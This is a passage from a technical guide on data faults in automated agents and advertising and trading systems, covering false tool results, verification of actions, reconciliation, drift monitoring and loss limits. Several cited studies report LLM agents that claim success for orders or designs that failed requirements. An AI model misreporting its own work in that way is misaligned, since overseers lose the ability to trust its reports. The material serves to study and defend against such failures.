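Yang and colleagues found that larger models often adopt fewer false tool results, which seems to conflict with the flat 60% error rate. The difference is whether the model's context contains a clue that the input is false. A model can redo a sum or compare a false answer with what it already knows, and a stronger model may do this better. In the ordering task, the models had nothing to compare the price with.

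Two of the same Claude models did better when they could check the results themselves. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave them false results from mathematical tools. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved 22 of 27 problems (81%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 21 of 29 (72%). These samples are too small to show that Sonnet is better, but both models rejected or corrected many false results.

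Both models solved every problem when the software made them reconsider their answer before submitting it. When checking was optional, they solved about 80% and called the checking tool in only 26 of the 109 runs with a false result. Reconsidering was easier than it would often be in practice, because the fault affected only one tool call and repeating the call returned the right value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection. Neither method would help an agent whose only information is the old price of $4.

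*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested faults with and without a visible clue. It delivered genuine tool results to the wrong task. For example, an agent told to cancel order 2941 received the status of order 1837 and cancelled that order instead. A model could detect this fault because the order numbers didn't match. Error rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

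Agents did much worse when the tool result was about the right object but was no longer valid, such as an old approval to share a file. Of 24 combinations of model and agent software, 22 failed in every trial. In the file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max made no mistakes when the result was about the wrong file, but failed every time the result was about the right file but out of date.

Adding a clue to the context helps, but not reliably. When Zhi and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the age and version of a very old result, it took the wrong action in 6 of 10 trials instead of all 10. When the context stated that the approval had been revoked, it took the wrong action in 2 of 10. In both tests the result was also about the wrong file, which gave the model a second clue.

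Ordinary code did better in the same study. One method gave each tool request an identifier and rejected any result that didn't belong to the current request. Another recorded the state of the file when the tool ran and blocked the action if the file had changed since. In the tests with GPT-5.5, each method prevented every wrong outcome and blocked no legitimate actions. A simpler check, which only confirmed that the result was about the right file, did not stop an agent from repeating an action it had already taken.

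### Warnings that leave the choice to the agent

A check can also warn the agent without blocking anything. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents a program that learns rules from normal tool results, for example that a price is always positive. If a new result breaks a rule, the program attaches a warning and lists other tools the agent could use.

On tasks with hidden tool faults, warnings that included a list of tools raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Warnings that told the agent something was wrong but left out the list made no measurable difference.

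The program flagged about 80% of faults in one test and raised false alarms on 1.4% of correct results. It caught only 46% of faults of types its learned rules didn't cover. An outdated price of $4 would pass rules that require positive numbers and correct totals, so this kind of check can't replace checking how old the data is.

### Checking again after a correction or a delay

When a gate corrects a price, the size and cost of the order change too, so the results of earlier checks may no longer hold. Suppose the shop's agent can spend up to $220 without approval. Its order for 60 items at $4 costs $240 and needs approval, but the corrected order for 30 items at $7 costs $210 and does not. If the gate instead corrected the price from $7 to $4, the original order would be within the limit and the corrected one would exceed it.

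*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) therefore recommends running every check again on the final order. The sequence of corrections also matters. Suppose the shop has $150 left in its weekly budget. If the gate corrects the price first, the budget check reduces the order from 30 items to 21, which cost $147 at the correct price of $7. If the budget check runs first, it uses the old price of $4 and reduces the order from 60 items to 37, which will cost $259. In a simulation of 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, the sequence changed the result in 86.

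The store of approved values can also become corrupted. A gate that doesn't test for changed units can approve a price in the wrong unit. The system may then add that price to the approved store and use it to "correct" accurate records. Besanson tried two precautions, which reduced this risk but did not remove it. Combining several gates does not help with a fault that none of them can detect.

An accurate price can go out of date between the decision and the action. If a supplier changes a price every 30 days on average, at a constant rate, and an order waits three days for approval, the price has about a 10% chance of changing in that time. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on, sending new information to pending decisions, and checking again when the action is due. Its experiments used artificial streams of decisions, so they don't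 show how often this problem occurs in real businesses.

### Checking that an action worked

An agent can base an order on an accurate price and still be wrong about whether the order went through. Suppose the shop's agent correctly orders 30 items at $7, and the supplier's system accepts the order but times out before it replies. If the agent tries again, the shop gets 60 items, and its average profit falls from $45 to zero.

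Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a program that repeats an action only after checking that the intended result is missing. Each request also carries an *idempotency key*, a code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

An action can succeed even though its reply never arrives, or its result can take time to appear in the database. An action can also be only partly completed, or fail because someone else has changed the record. The program must therefore check the whole result, and should not count an invoice with the wrong amount as a success.

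The researchers tested the program in a simulator, where an agent had to activate a customer's account or record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% for the customer task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. In the customer task, the agent had to send exactly one welcome message, and its success rate rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison favours the new program because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys. Each result comes from only 25 runs with one small model.

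In a separate test, an agent that checked the result but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full program and 58% for the ordinary agent. The difference between 80% and 72% could be chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from checking.

A tool can also return a wrong report instead of no reply. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, notes that a successful tool call doesn't show that the agent completed its task. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), some tools reported success when the requested change had not happened, and others reported failure when it had. Checking the actual state reduced agents' wrong final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled score, across 144 matched pairs of runs. The check did not help the GPT model tested because it was already cautious about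 claiming success.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested a stricter rule on agents that create computer-aided designs. The software required them to measure a design before claiming success. Without the rule, 22 of 156 runs ended with the agent claiming success for a design that failed at least one requirement. The rule reduced that number to 5. The shop could apply the same rule by making its agent look up each order in the supplier's system, and compare the quantity and price with what it intended, before reporting the order complete.

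## Monitoring results against a second measurement

Looking up an order in the supplier's system can confirm that one action worked, but not whether hundreds of actions together are making money. The agent's own success metric may not show that either. When the shop's tag counted every sale twice, the recorded cost per sale stayed on target because the same inflated count was used both to set bids and to measure the result. Watching that figure more closely or for longer would not have helped, so the owner needs a second count of the same sales.

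### What makes a measurement independent

The second count has to come from a different source, or it will contain the same errors. An analytics dashboard that reads the shop's tag would show 40 sales when customers made 20 purchases, just as the advertising platform does. The records of the shop's card payment processor would show 20.

The count also has to reach the owner by a different route, because one faulty program can corrupt data from two good sources. Some companies process their data in two separate pipelines, and lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to errors in experiments, recommends comparing the results. A difference points to a fault in the processing. But if both pipelines start from the same tag, the comparison won't reveal the tag's errors, because both results will contain them.

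Finally, the second count must not affect the agent's reward. If an owner rewarded the agent for recorded payments because they are more accurate than the tag, the agent would favour advertisements whose payments overstate their value, such as those that attract customers who later return the goods. The owner would then need another measurement, perhaps refund records, to check the payments.

Who does the measuring can also matter. Fortune (2016) reported that the advertising group Publicis called for outside companies to verify Facebook's figures after Facebook disclosed an error in one of its video metrics that year. But an outside company that works from the platform's own files could repeat the platform's errors.

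### Comparing reported sales with payments

*Reconciliation* compares two sets of records that should agree. Suppose the shop's tag is set to run on every online order, whether or not the customer clicked an advertisement, and the shop takes 400 online payments a week. Some customers block the tag or close the page too soon, so it normally records 95% of orders, or 380 a week. If each order has the same 5% chance of going unrecorded, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 4.4 orders. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the weekly count is below 367 or above 393. This would happen by chance about once in seven years.

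A tag that counts every sale twice would record about 760 orders. A subtler fault might leave out orders paid through one payment company. If those orders make up 10% of the total, the count falls to 342, and the alarm goes off in the first week. Comparing the tag's count with earlier weeks would probably miss this fault. Weekly sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 19, so 342 is only two standard deviations below normal. Reconciliation removes most of that variation because both records count the same purchases.

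Smaller faults take longer to find. A fault that hides 2% of orders would usually pass the weekly check, and a check on four weeks of orders combined would catch it only about two times in three. Real ratios also vary more than the formula allows, since the two systems may end their day at different hours or treat cancelled orders differently. The shop should base its limits on how much the ratio varied in past weeks when the tag was confirmed to be working.

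Matching individual orders can reveal faults that don't show in the totals. A tag that misses 40 orders and duplicates another 40 still reports the right number of orders. Each sale the tag reports should match exactly one payment, so the shop can find the duplicates and the missing orders separately. It can also find the abandoned basket that passed the schema check, because it has no matching payment. Google's modeled conversions are estimates that don't correspond to individual orders, so the shop has to leave them out of the comparison.

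A payment doesn't show which advertisement caused it, or whether any did, so the two records still agree if the platform credits an order to the wrong advertisement. The ratio can also fall when the tag is working as designed, for example because more customers have started to block tags. The shop would see the same drop if a website update had broken the tag for some browsers.

### The sample-ratio test for experiments

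An owner who tests a proxy with a randomised experiment relies on the experiment's records, which can also be faulty. The owner can check those records against a second measurement, the planned split between groups, which is known before any data arrive.

Suppose the plan assigns half of the users to each version of a page, and the records show 50,000 in one group and 51,000 in the other. The expected number in each is 50,500, so

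chi-squared = 500² ÷ 50,500 + 500² ÷ 50,500 = 9.9.

The p-value is about 0.002. A correct experiment would produce a gap this large about once in 600 attempts, so a fault in the assignment or the logging is a likely explanation. Experimenters call such a gap a *sample ratio mismatch*.

According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's experiments had a mismatch, and at LinkedIn the figure used to be about 10% for experiments that analysed only users who met some condition. Microsoft withholds an experiment's results until the experiment passes the test. An experiment fails if its p-value is below 0.0005, so the example above would pass. With 101,000 users, the groups would have to differ by about 1,100 to fail. At that threshold, a company that runs 10,000 sound experiments a year and tests each once would get about five false alarms, compared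 with 100 at the more common threshold of 0.01.

A gap of a few per cent can reverse a result, because the missing users are often the ones the change affected most. When a team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of rotating pictures on a page from 12 to 16, recorded engagement fell. Some people had clicked so much more that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them. After the team corrected the filter, the results showed a rise. At eBay, a new version slowed the site in one country, so bots performed fewer actions per minute and passed the filter, which made the test group there about 11% too large.

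Slow pages can also lose real customers. In one experiment described on lukasvermeer.nl, the new page took about five seconds longer to load, and the records included 9,463 people for the old page but only 7,681 for the new one. The new page's conversion rate looked 1% higher, but if the 1,782 missing people had left without buying, it was actually 18% lower.

Mismatches can start at any stage, from assigning users to analysing the logs. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* includes redirects that fail for one group, crashes that destroy the logs, and customers who share a link to the version with a discount. Some causes do little harm, such as a bug that gave the control group 49.9% of users instead of 50% but still assigned them at random. The test can't distinguish this from a harmful fault, so someone has to investigate. Microsoft's engineers start by checking whether the mismatch is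 confined to one group of users, such as those on a particular browser.

#### Testing more than once

The ordinary chi-squared test is valid only if the owner runs it once. Running it every day makes a false alarm more likely, but waiting until the end wastes the experiment if the fault was there from the start. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a test that the owner can run after every new user. The test calculates the odds that the split differs from the plan and, with a 5% limit on false alarms, raises an alarm when the odds reach 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the experiment is sound, the chance that the odds ever reach 20 is at most 5%.

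The drawback is that the test needs stronger evidence. With groups of 50,000 and 51,000 users, the odds are only about 0.6 if the test initially treats every possible split as equally likely. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating on splits close to the planned one, which makes the test more sensitive to small faults.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared a repeated chi-squared test with a sequential test on 519 eBay experiments that had run for an average of 29 days. Only 28% of the chi-squared test's alarms were real, compared with 95% of the sequential test's. Both tests found about 48% of the mismatches. But the researchers designed the sequential test to ignore small gaps and counted a mismatch as real only if the groups differed by more than 1%, so some of the chi-squared test's "false" alarms may have been small but genuine faults.

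Two groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns. It found that 25% of the differences between the campaigns' audiences were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A check that only counts people would miss these differences. It would also miss a tag that records every sale twice, because the number of people stays the same. This check is also hard to apply to an agent that keeps moving customers towards the better-performing version, because there is no fixed split to compare the counts with.

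### Watching inputs and predictions when outcomes arrive late

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, it can check for *drift*, which means that new applications, or the model's predictions about them, differ from past ones.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured how often statistical tests detected changes, such as added noise or rotation, in two sets of images. The best method overall compared a classifier's predictions on the altered images with its predictions on unaltered ones. The table shows how often this method detected a change.

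| Size of change | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. For example, photographs of objects from new angles set off an alarm, but the classifier was still accurate. To separate harmless changes from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues checked the classifier's answers on the most unusual new images. The number of correct labels they needed was only about 0.1% to 1% of the full sample size. Unlike an image, which a person can label immediately, a loan can't be labeled until the borrower repays or defaults.

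*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no outcome data. It generates many slightly different versions of a model, all consistent with the training data, and measures how often their outputs differ from the original's. If they differ much more often on new records than on old ones, the method raises an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, the method detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. However, versions trained on the same false sales records could all give the same wrong answer.

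Drift alarms can also miss a real loss of accuracy. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model whose share of correct positive predictions fell from 78% to below 70%. One monitor of the model's inputs never raised an alarm, and another raised occasional alarms unrelated to how much the data had changed. Checking predictions against actual outcomes detected the decline soon after it began when outcomes were available immediately, but never raised an alarm during the simulation when outcomes were delayed by a realistic period of months or years.

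In supply-chain forecasting, outcomes arrive sooner, but detection still involves a trade-off between speed and reliability. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that monitoring forecast errors caught 92% of changes but took 12 days, while statistical tests took 6 days but raised more false alarms.

#### False alarms on small batches

Many companies measure drift with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide a field's values into bins and calculate

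PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × log(new share ÷ old share).

A population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 commonly triggers an alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this threshold on 30 days of income data with no drift. PSI triggered an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day, and almost never with 300 or more. Small samples vary so much that, with ten bins and a large reference dataset, PSI averages about 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18 for 50 records even when nothing has changed.

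The older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average and detected large changes on up to 90% of days. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without them. Fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would raise a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software probably applied the stricter threshold in both cases.

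Even correct alarms don't always lead to better models. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously from new data. In 12 of 29 setups, more correct alarms correlated with significantly higher error, and in 2 they correlated with lower error. These correlations changed considerably when the researchers used a different rule for deciding which alarms were correct.

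### Telling a broken tag from a change in customers

A drift alarm alone can't show whether customers have changed or a program has started recording them differently. If the average age of loan applicants falls by ten years, the lender may have become popular with students, or a form may have started filling in a default date of birth. Combining the checks narrows the possible causes, as the table shows for the shop.

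| Event | Tag's sales ÷ online payments | Planned 50/50 split | Inputs and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag starts counting every sale twice | Doubles | No change | No change until the model retrains |
| Customers buy less | No change | No change | May change |
| One version of a page loses visitor records | May fall | Uneven | Little change |
| The website records some customers' locations wrongly | No change | No change | Change |

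A double-counting tag does not change the bidding model's inputs such as the words of a search and the customer's device. Drift monitoring would therefore detect the fault only after the model had learned from the false sales and its predictions had risen towards 4%, whereas reconciliation could detect it within a day.

The last row has the same pattern as a real change in where customers live. The shop could tell the two apart by comparing the locations on its website with the delivery addresses on its orders.

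### The error in Facebook's lift tests

Many advertisers used Facebook's free Conversion Lift tool as a second measurement, running randomised experiments to estimate how many extra sales their advertisements caused. AdExchanger's *Facebook Conversion Lift Measurement Issue Goes Undetected For 12 Months* (2020) reports that from August 15, 2019 to August 31, 2020, the tool undercounted sales among people who had seen the advertisements. Facebook had moved the data to a new pipeline, which changed how it logged some advertisement views. The error affected several thousand advertisers.

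AdExchanger gives no figure for the undercount, but even a small undercount could be serious. Suppose a group that doesn't see a campaign makes 1,000 purchases and an equal group that sees it makes 1,100, so the campaign has caused 100 extra purchases. If the tool misses 5% of the purchases in the group that saw the campaign, it counts 1,045, and the campaign appears to have caused only 45. If the campaign cost $4,000, each extra purchase appears to cost $89 instead of $40, and the advertiser may cancel a campaign that was worth running.

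The result might not have looked suspicious, because advertisers already knew that last-click counts tend to be too high, and a low figure from an experiment would have seemed to confirm it. The sample-ratio test wouldn't have caught the fault either, because the fault affected the count of sales, not the assignment of people. Gordon and colleagues checked 663 Facebook experiments that started while the fault was present and found that the groups matched the planned splits. The error didn't affect their own results because they took the sales data from an earlier point in Facebook's system.

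Facebook found the error in late August 2020, though AdExchanger's account doesn't explain how. It repaired the tool on September 1 but told advertisers only in mid-November, saying it had needed time to assess the effect on each experiment. During the investigation it found two smaller faults in the same tool. LinkedIn found two errors in its advertising figures that August and also waited to disclose them, according to MediaPost.

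Facebook offered advertising credits to customers it judged "meaningfully affected". An agency told AdExchanger that one client had spent millions of dollars on Facebook during the period and received tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Facebook based the amounts on its own estimate of how the error had changed each advertiser's spending, an effect that is hard to know without asking the advertiser.

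Facebook said it had since added monitoring. An advertiser could also check the tool by turning its advertisements off in some cities, as eBay did, and comparing its own payment records between cities. This test wouldn't use Facebook's logs, so the pipeline fault could not have affected the sales figures. But the test would give a clear answer only if the differences in sales were large, and a small shop might not have enough customers to detect an undercount of 5%.

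## Limiting losses and recovering after a data fault

Even a good second measurement can take days or weeks to reveal a fault, and the agent keeps spending in the meantime. The cost is roughly

loss = money wasted per day × days until someone stops the waste.

A company that spends $5,000 a day and wastes half of it loses $15,000 in six days. Stopping the waste after three days or halving the daily waste would each cut the loss to $7,500, and doing both would cut it to $3,750. Better monitoring helps stop the waste sooner, and spending caps reduce the daily waste, even from faults nobody has thought to check for.

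### Caps on spending and on single actions

The simplest cap is a fixed budget. When the shop's tag counted every sale twice, its agent spent $2,400 in a week and lost $600. With a budget of $800, each bid would still have been too high, but the shop would have paid for fewer of them. It would have made 10 sales worth $600 and lost only $200.

An advertising platform can let a campaign spend more than its daily budget. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can spend up to twice their average daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month. Google pays any costs above either limit. An advertiser with a daily budget of $5,000 could therefore spend $10,000 a day on inflated bids and reach its monthly limit of $152,000 in about 15 days. The campaign then stops, but the limit resets on the first of the next month, according to Google's *Why daily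 costs might exceed your average daily budget*, whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers can't opt out of the higher daily spending. An advertiser that can't risk more than $5,000 in a day has to set a daily budget of $2,500, which also halves what it can spend in a month.

A cap can also apply to each action. If the shop never bids more than $1.20 per click, the faulty tag raises its usual bid from $0.80 to $1.20 instead of $1.60. At a sales rate of 2%, each sale then costs $60, and the shop breaks even. But the cap blocks a correct bid of $2.00 for a click with a 5% chance of a sale. It also doesn't limit the bid for a click with a 0.5% chance, which doubles from $0.20 to $0.40, so each sale costs $80.

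Google advises against bid limits in target-cost bidding because they restrict optimisation, which is reasonable while the predictions are sound. But a cap set far above the usual bids, at $5 for example, would rarely interfere and would still block an $80 bid caused by a misplaced decimal point.

### Limits on how fast a bid or price can change

Suppose the agent can raise a bid by at most 10% a day. After the tag starts counting every sale twice, the bid takes eight days to climb from $0.80 to $1.60, and passes the break-even point of $1.20 on the fifth day. A daily comparison of the tag's count with the shop's payments would find the fault well before then.

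The limit also slows the response to real changes. If a holiday doubles the sales rate for a week, the agent bids too little for the whole week. If the limit applies to reductions too, the bid takes seven days to halve after the shop repairs the tag. A bidding agent should therefore be free to cut its bids at once. For a pricing agent, a sudden fall is usually more dangerous than a rise, because a price below cost can attract many buyers.

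A daily limit won't stop a slow drift. A bid that rises by 1% a day doubles in 70 days without breaking the 10% rule, so the shop also needs a fixed cap.

### Trying a change on a small share of traffic

Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new software and settings trigger most of the company's incidents. It recommends *canarying*, which means trying a change on a small part of a system before releasing it everywhere. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%.

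A rate that low is easy to miss, so engineers should compare the new version with the old one over the same period. Comparing the system before and after a change is riskier, because people use many services differently on a Monday than on a Sunday. According to Google Cloud, the Google-owned navigation app Waze estimates that canarying can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

Google's calculation assumes that finding the fault takes about as long with 5% of traffic as with all of it. That is reasonable for crashes on a busy website but often wrong for sales. Suppose an advertiser spends $5,000 a day and expects 125 sales, and a new bidding model cuts sales by 10%, wasting $500 a day. To distinguish that drop from chance at three standard deviations, the new model must handle traffic that would normally produce about 900 sales. This takes 7.2 days with all the advertiser's traffic and 144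 days with 5% of it, and the advertiser wastes $3,600 in either case.

Canarying saves money when the time it takes to notice a fault doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, for example because nobody looks at the results until Monday. If the new model wastes half the budget and nobody looks for six days, a trial on 5% of traffic loses $750, while a full rollout loses $15,000.

The comparison also fails if both versions use the same bad records, such as those from the shop's double-counting tag. Google recommends checking against a fixed standard as well, since the two versions can get worse together.

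### Automatic stops and safe fallbacks

An automatic stop takes effect as soon as a measurement passes a limit, without waiting for someone to read an alarm. The owner has to decide in advance whether the agent will then do nothing, follow a fixed rule, or keep using the last value that passed every check. The table shows the shop's weekly profit under three responses to an alarm about its tag.

| Response | The tag is counting twice | The alarm is false |
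|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | −$600 | $400 |
| Stop advertising | $0 | $0 |
| Keep bidding $0.80 | $400 | $400 |

Stopping is better than continuing only if there is more than a 40% chance that the alarm is real. Keeping the last good bid is better still, because the true sales rate hasn't changed. That bid gets worse with age, so it should expire after a set time.

Doing nothing loses money when customers still need serving. If a grocer's agent responds to an alarm by ordering no milk, the grocer will have none to sell. For some agents, doing nothing also leaves an earlier mistake in place. If a pricing agent stops after setting a price too low, the website keeps selling at that price. A trading firm that stops trading still owns what it has bought and can keep losing money on it.

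### Bidding on uncertain estimates

An agent can also limit its losses by bidding less when it has little data. If the shop's agent always bids on a sales rate one standard deviation below its estimate, it bids $0.62 instead of $0.80 after 1,000 clicks, and $0.78 after 100,000. It loses some auctions worth winning but overpays less often, and it gives up little profit once it has plenty of data.

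Han, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead base bids on the upper end of the likely range of values. For past auctions that the prediction model did not train on, their method subtracts each predicted value from the actual one. It then adds a high percentile of these errors to each new prediction.

If the model's predictions have nearly always been too high, even a high percentile can be negative. An adjustment of −0.2 percentage points would lower a predicted sales rate from 2% to 1.8%, and the shop's bid from $0.80 to $0.72. If the predictions are right on average but noisy, the adjustment is positive, and the agent bids more. The method therefore corrects some biased predictions, but it doesn't make the agent more cautious when predictions are noisy.

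The algorithm uses the upper end because any set of bids that meets the owner's target for return on spending at the true values also meets it at these higher values. The best set of bids therefore remains among those the algorithm can choose, whereas a low estimate might rule it out.

Han and colleagues prove that the agent never exceeds its budget. Their other guarantees are weaker and depend on

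ξ = largest error in an adjusted value ÷ smallest true value.

The agent gets at least 1 ÷ (1 + ξ) of the best possible value and spends at most 1 + ξ times what the target allows, with a probability the owner chooses, such as 90%. Both limits leave out terms that become relatively small over many auctions. If the lowest true sales rate is 0.5% and the largest error is 0.5 percentage points, ξ is 1. The shop is then guaranteed, with that probability, only half the best possible value, and it could pay $80 per sale against a target of $40.

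The proof assumes that the records are independent, that the past data include every type of auction the agent will meet, and that conditions change only by a limited amount from one auction to the next. It also assumes an auction format, such as second-price, in which a bidder does best by bidding its true value. Above all, the past results have to be accurate. If the tag counts every sale twice throughout the past data, the predictions match the records and the adjustment leaves the bids twice as high as they should be.

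The guarantee also requires every auction's true value to fall within its range. For 90% confidence over 1,500 auctions, the chance that any given range misses the true value can be at most 1 in 15,000. Establishing this normally takes about 15,000 comparable past records. The experiments on real data used at most 10,000 records, so they show whether the adjustment is useful but don't test the guarantee.

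On data from more than 80 campaigns on an e-commerce platform, the adjusted bids scored about 98% as well as bids based on the measured sales rates, compared with 94% for bids based on unadjusted predictions. The score counted conversions, with a penalty for exceeding the target cost. In a simulation where the predictions were already unbiased, the difference was only half a percentage point.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

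On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a program failed to register that it had already filled its customers' orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the smaller orders had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, and Knight didn't retest it.

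In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme began on August 1, that server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

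The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight's staff could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to orders. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one had come from. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and its figures fell behind when trading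 was heavy.

Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of these positions, which would be only $140,000 on $2 million. An automatic stop would therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if it had taken a minute to take effect.

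Knight also had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, and no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price, but this check didn't cover the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. A price check also can't stop a program from sending far too many orders at normal prices.

Staged release didn't help either. Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but the orders that triggered the fault arrived only on August 1. During the crisis, engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

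A data fault had exposed problems with Knight's controls ten months earlier. After a weekend exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether it could stop wrong orders from other systems, and it had no way to test whether its systems were using old data.

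### What brokers must check before sending an order

The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), already required many of the missing controls. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period. The broker must control the financial limits itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

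Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months before the loss. In its original assessment, the company had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set unreasonable limits, left some types of order out of their price checks, or raised a limit temporarily and never lowered it again. FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and written procedures for "soft" blocks, which let staff release an order after reviewing it. For price checks, it suggests using the last sale price or the previous day's closing price when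 the current market price is missing.

The rule doesn't apply to a shop, but a shop could copy its check on orders placed over a short period. If the shop's purchasing agent places the same order for 30 items ten times in an hour, each order has a normal price and size, but the total is clearly wrong.

### Excluding bad data from Google's bidding

Stopping an agent doesn't remove the bad records it has learned from. Google's data exclusions make its bidding system ignore clicks from chosen dates and any conversions that followed them. Those conversions still appear in the advertiser's reports.

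The excluded dates have to cover the affected clicks, which can come before the fault. In Google's example, conversion uploads go wrong from October 15 to 18, and customers take five days to convert. The advertiser should exclude October 10 to 18, because someone who clicked on October 10 might have bought on October 15. Google recommends covering at least 90% of the affected clicks.

Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* adds that an exclusion for a planned outage usually takes effect within a day. After an exclusion for past dates, performance begins to settle within a few days. If the fault affected a week or more of clicks, fluctuations can continue for one or two conversion cycles, which is about five to ten days if customers take five days to buy.

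Fluctuations persist partly because a data exclusion changes only the predicted conversion rate, not the rest of the bidding history, as Google's *Shopping campaign performance fluctuations* explains. Bids also depend on a multiplier, which the system may have adjusted to fit the false results. Bids and spending can drop for a while, and Google suggests loosening the target until they recover. The advertiser then has to remember to restore the target. This matters more since August 2026, when Google made budget-limited campaigns follow their stated targets more closely.

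Long exclusions are riskier because they leave the system with less data. Google warns that excluding more than seven days can, in rare cases, cause large changes in spending. Each exclusion can cover at most 14 days, according to Google's *BiddingDataExclusion*. If the shop's tag counted every sale twice throughout March, and customers took up to five days to buy, the shop would need three exclusions to cover 36 days.

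Whether it is worth dropping the affected data depends on how much older data the system uses. In the earlier example, the platform trained on three months of clicks, and the March records raised its estimate of the sales rate by a third. Without the March records, it would still have about 400 sales from 20,000 clicks, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. A system that relies mainly on the last few weeks would have almost nothing left to learn from.

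Google also advises advertisers not to remove an exclusion, even after they have corrected the records. An advertiser that wants accurate reports can upload the missing conversions, but should wait at least five days after applying the exclusion.

### Rollback, retraining and past decisions

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a program or model. It is quickest when a company keeps the old version ready beside the new one and can redirect traffic to it, though Google notes that this takes twice as many resources. The old version also has to work with the current data and settings. Knight's old version did not, because the meaning of a setting had changed. A company should therefore test a rollback before it needs one.

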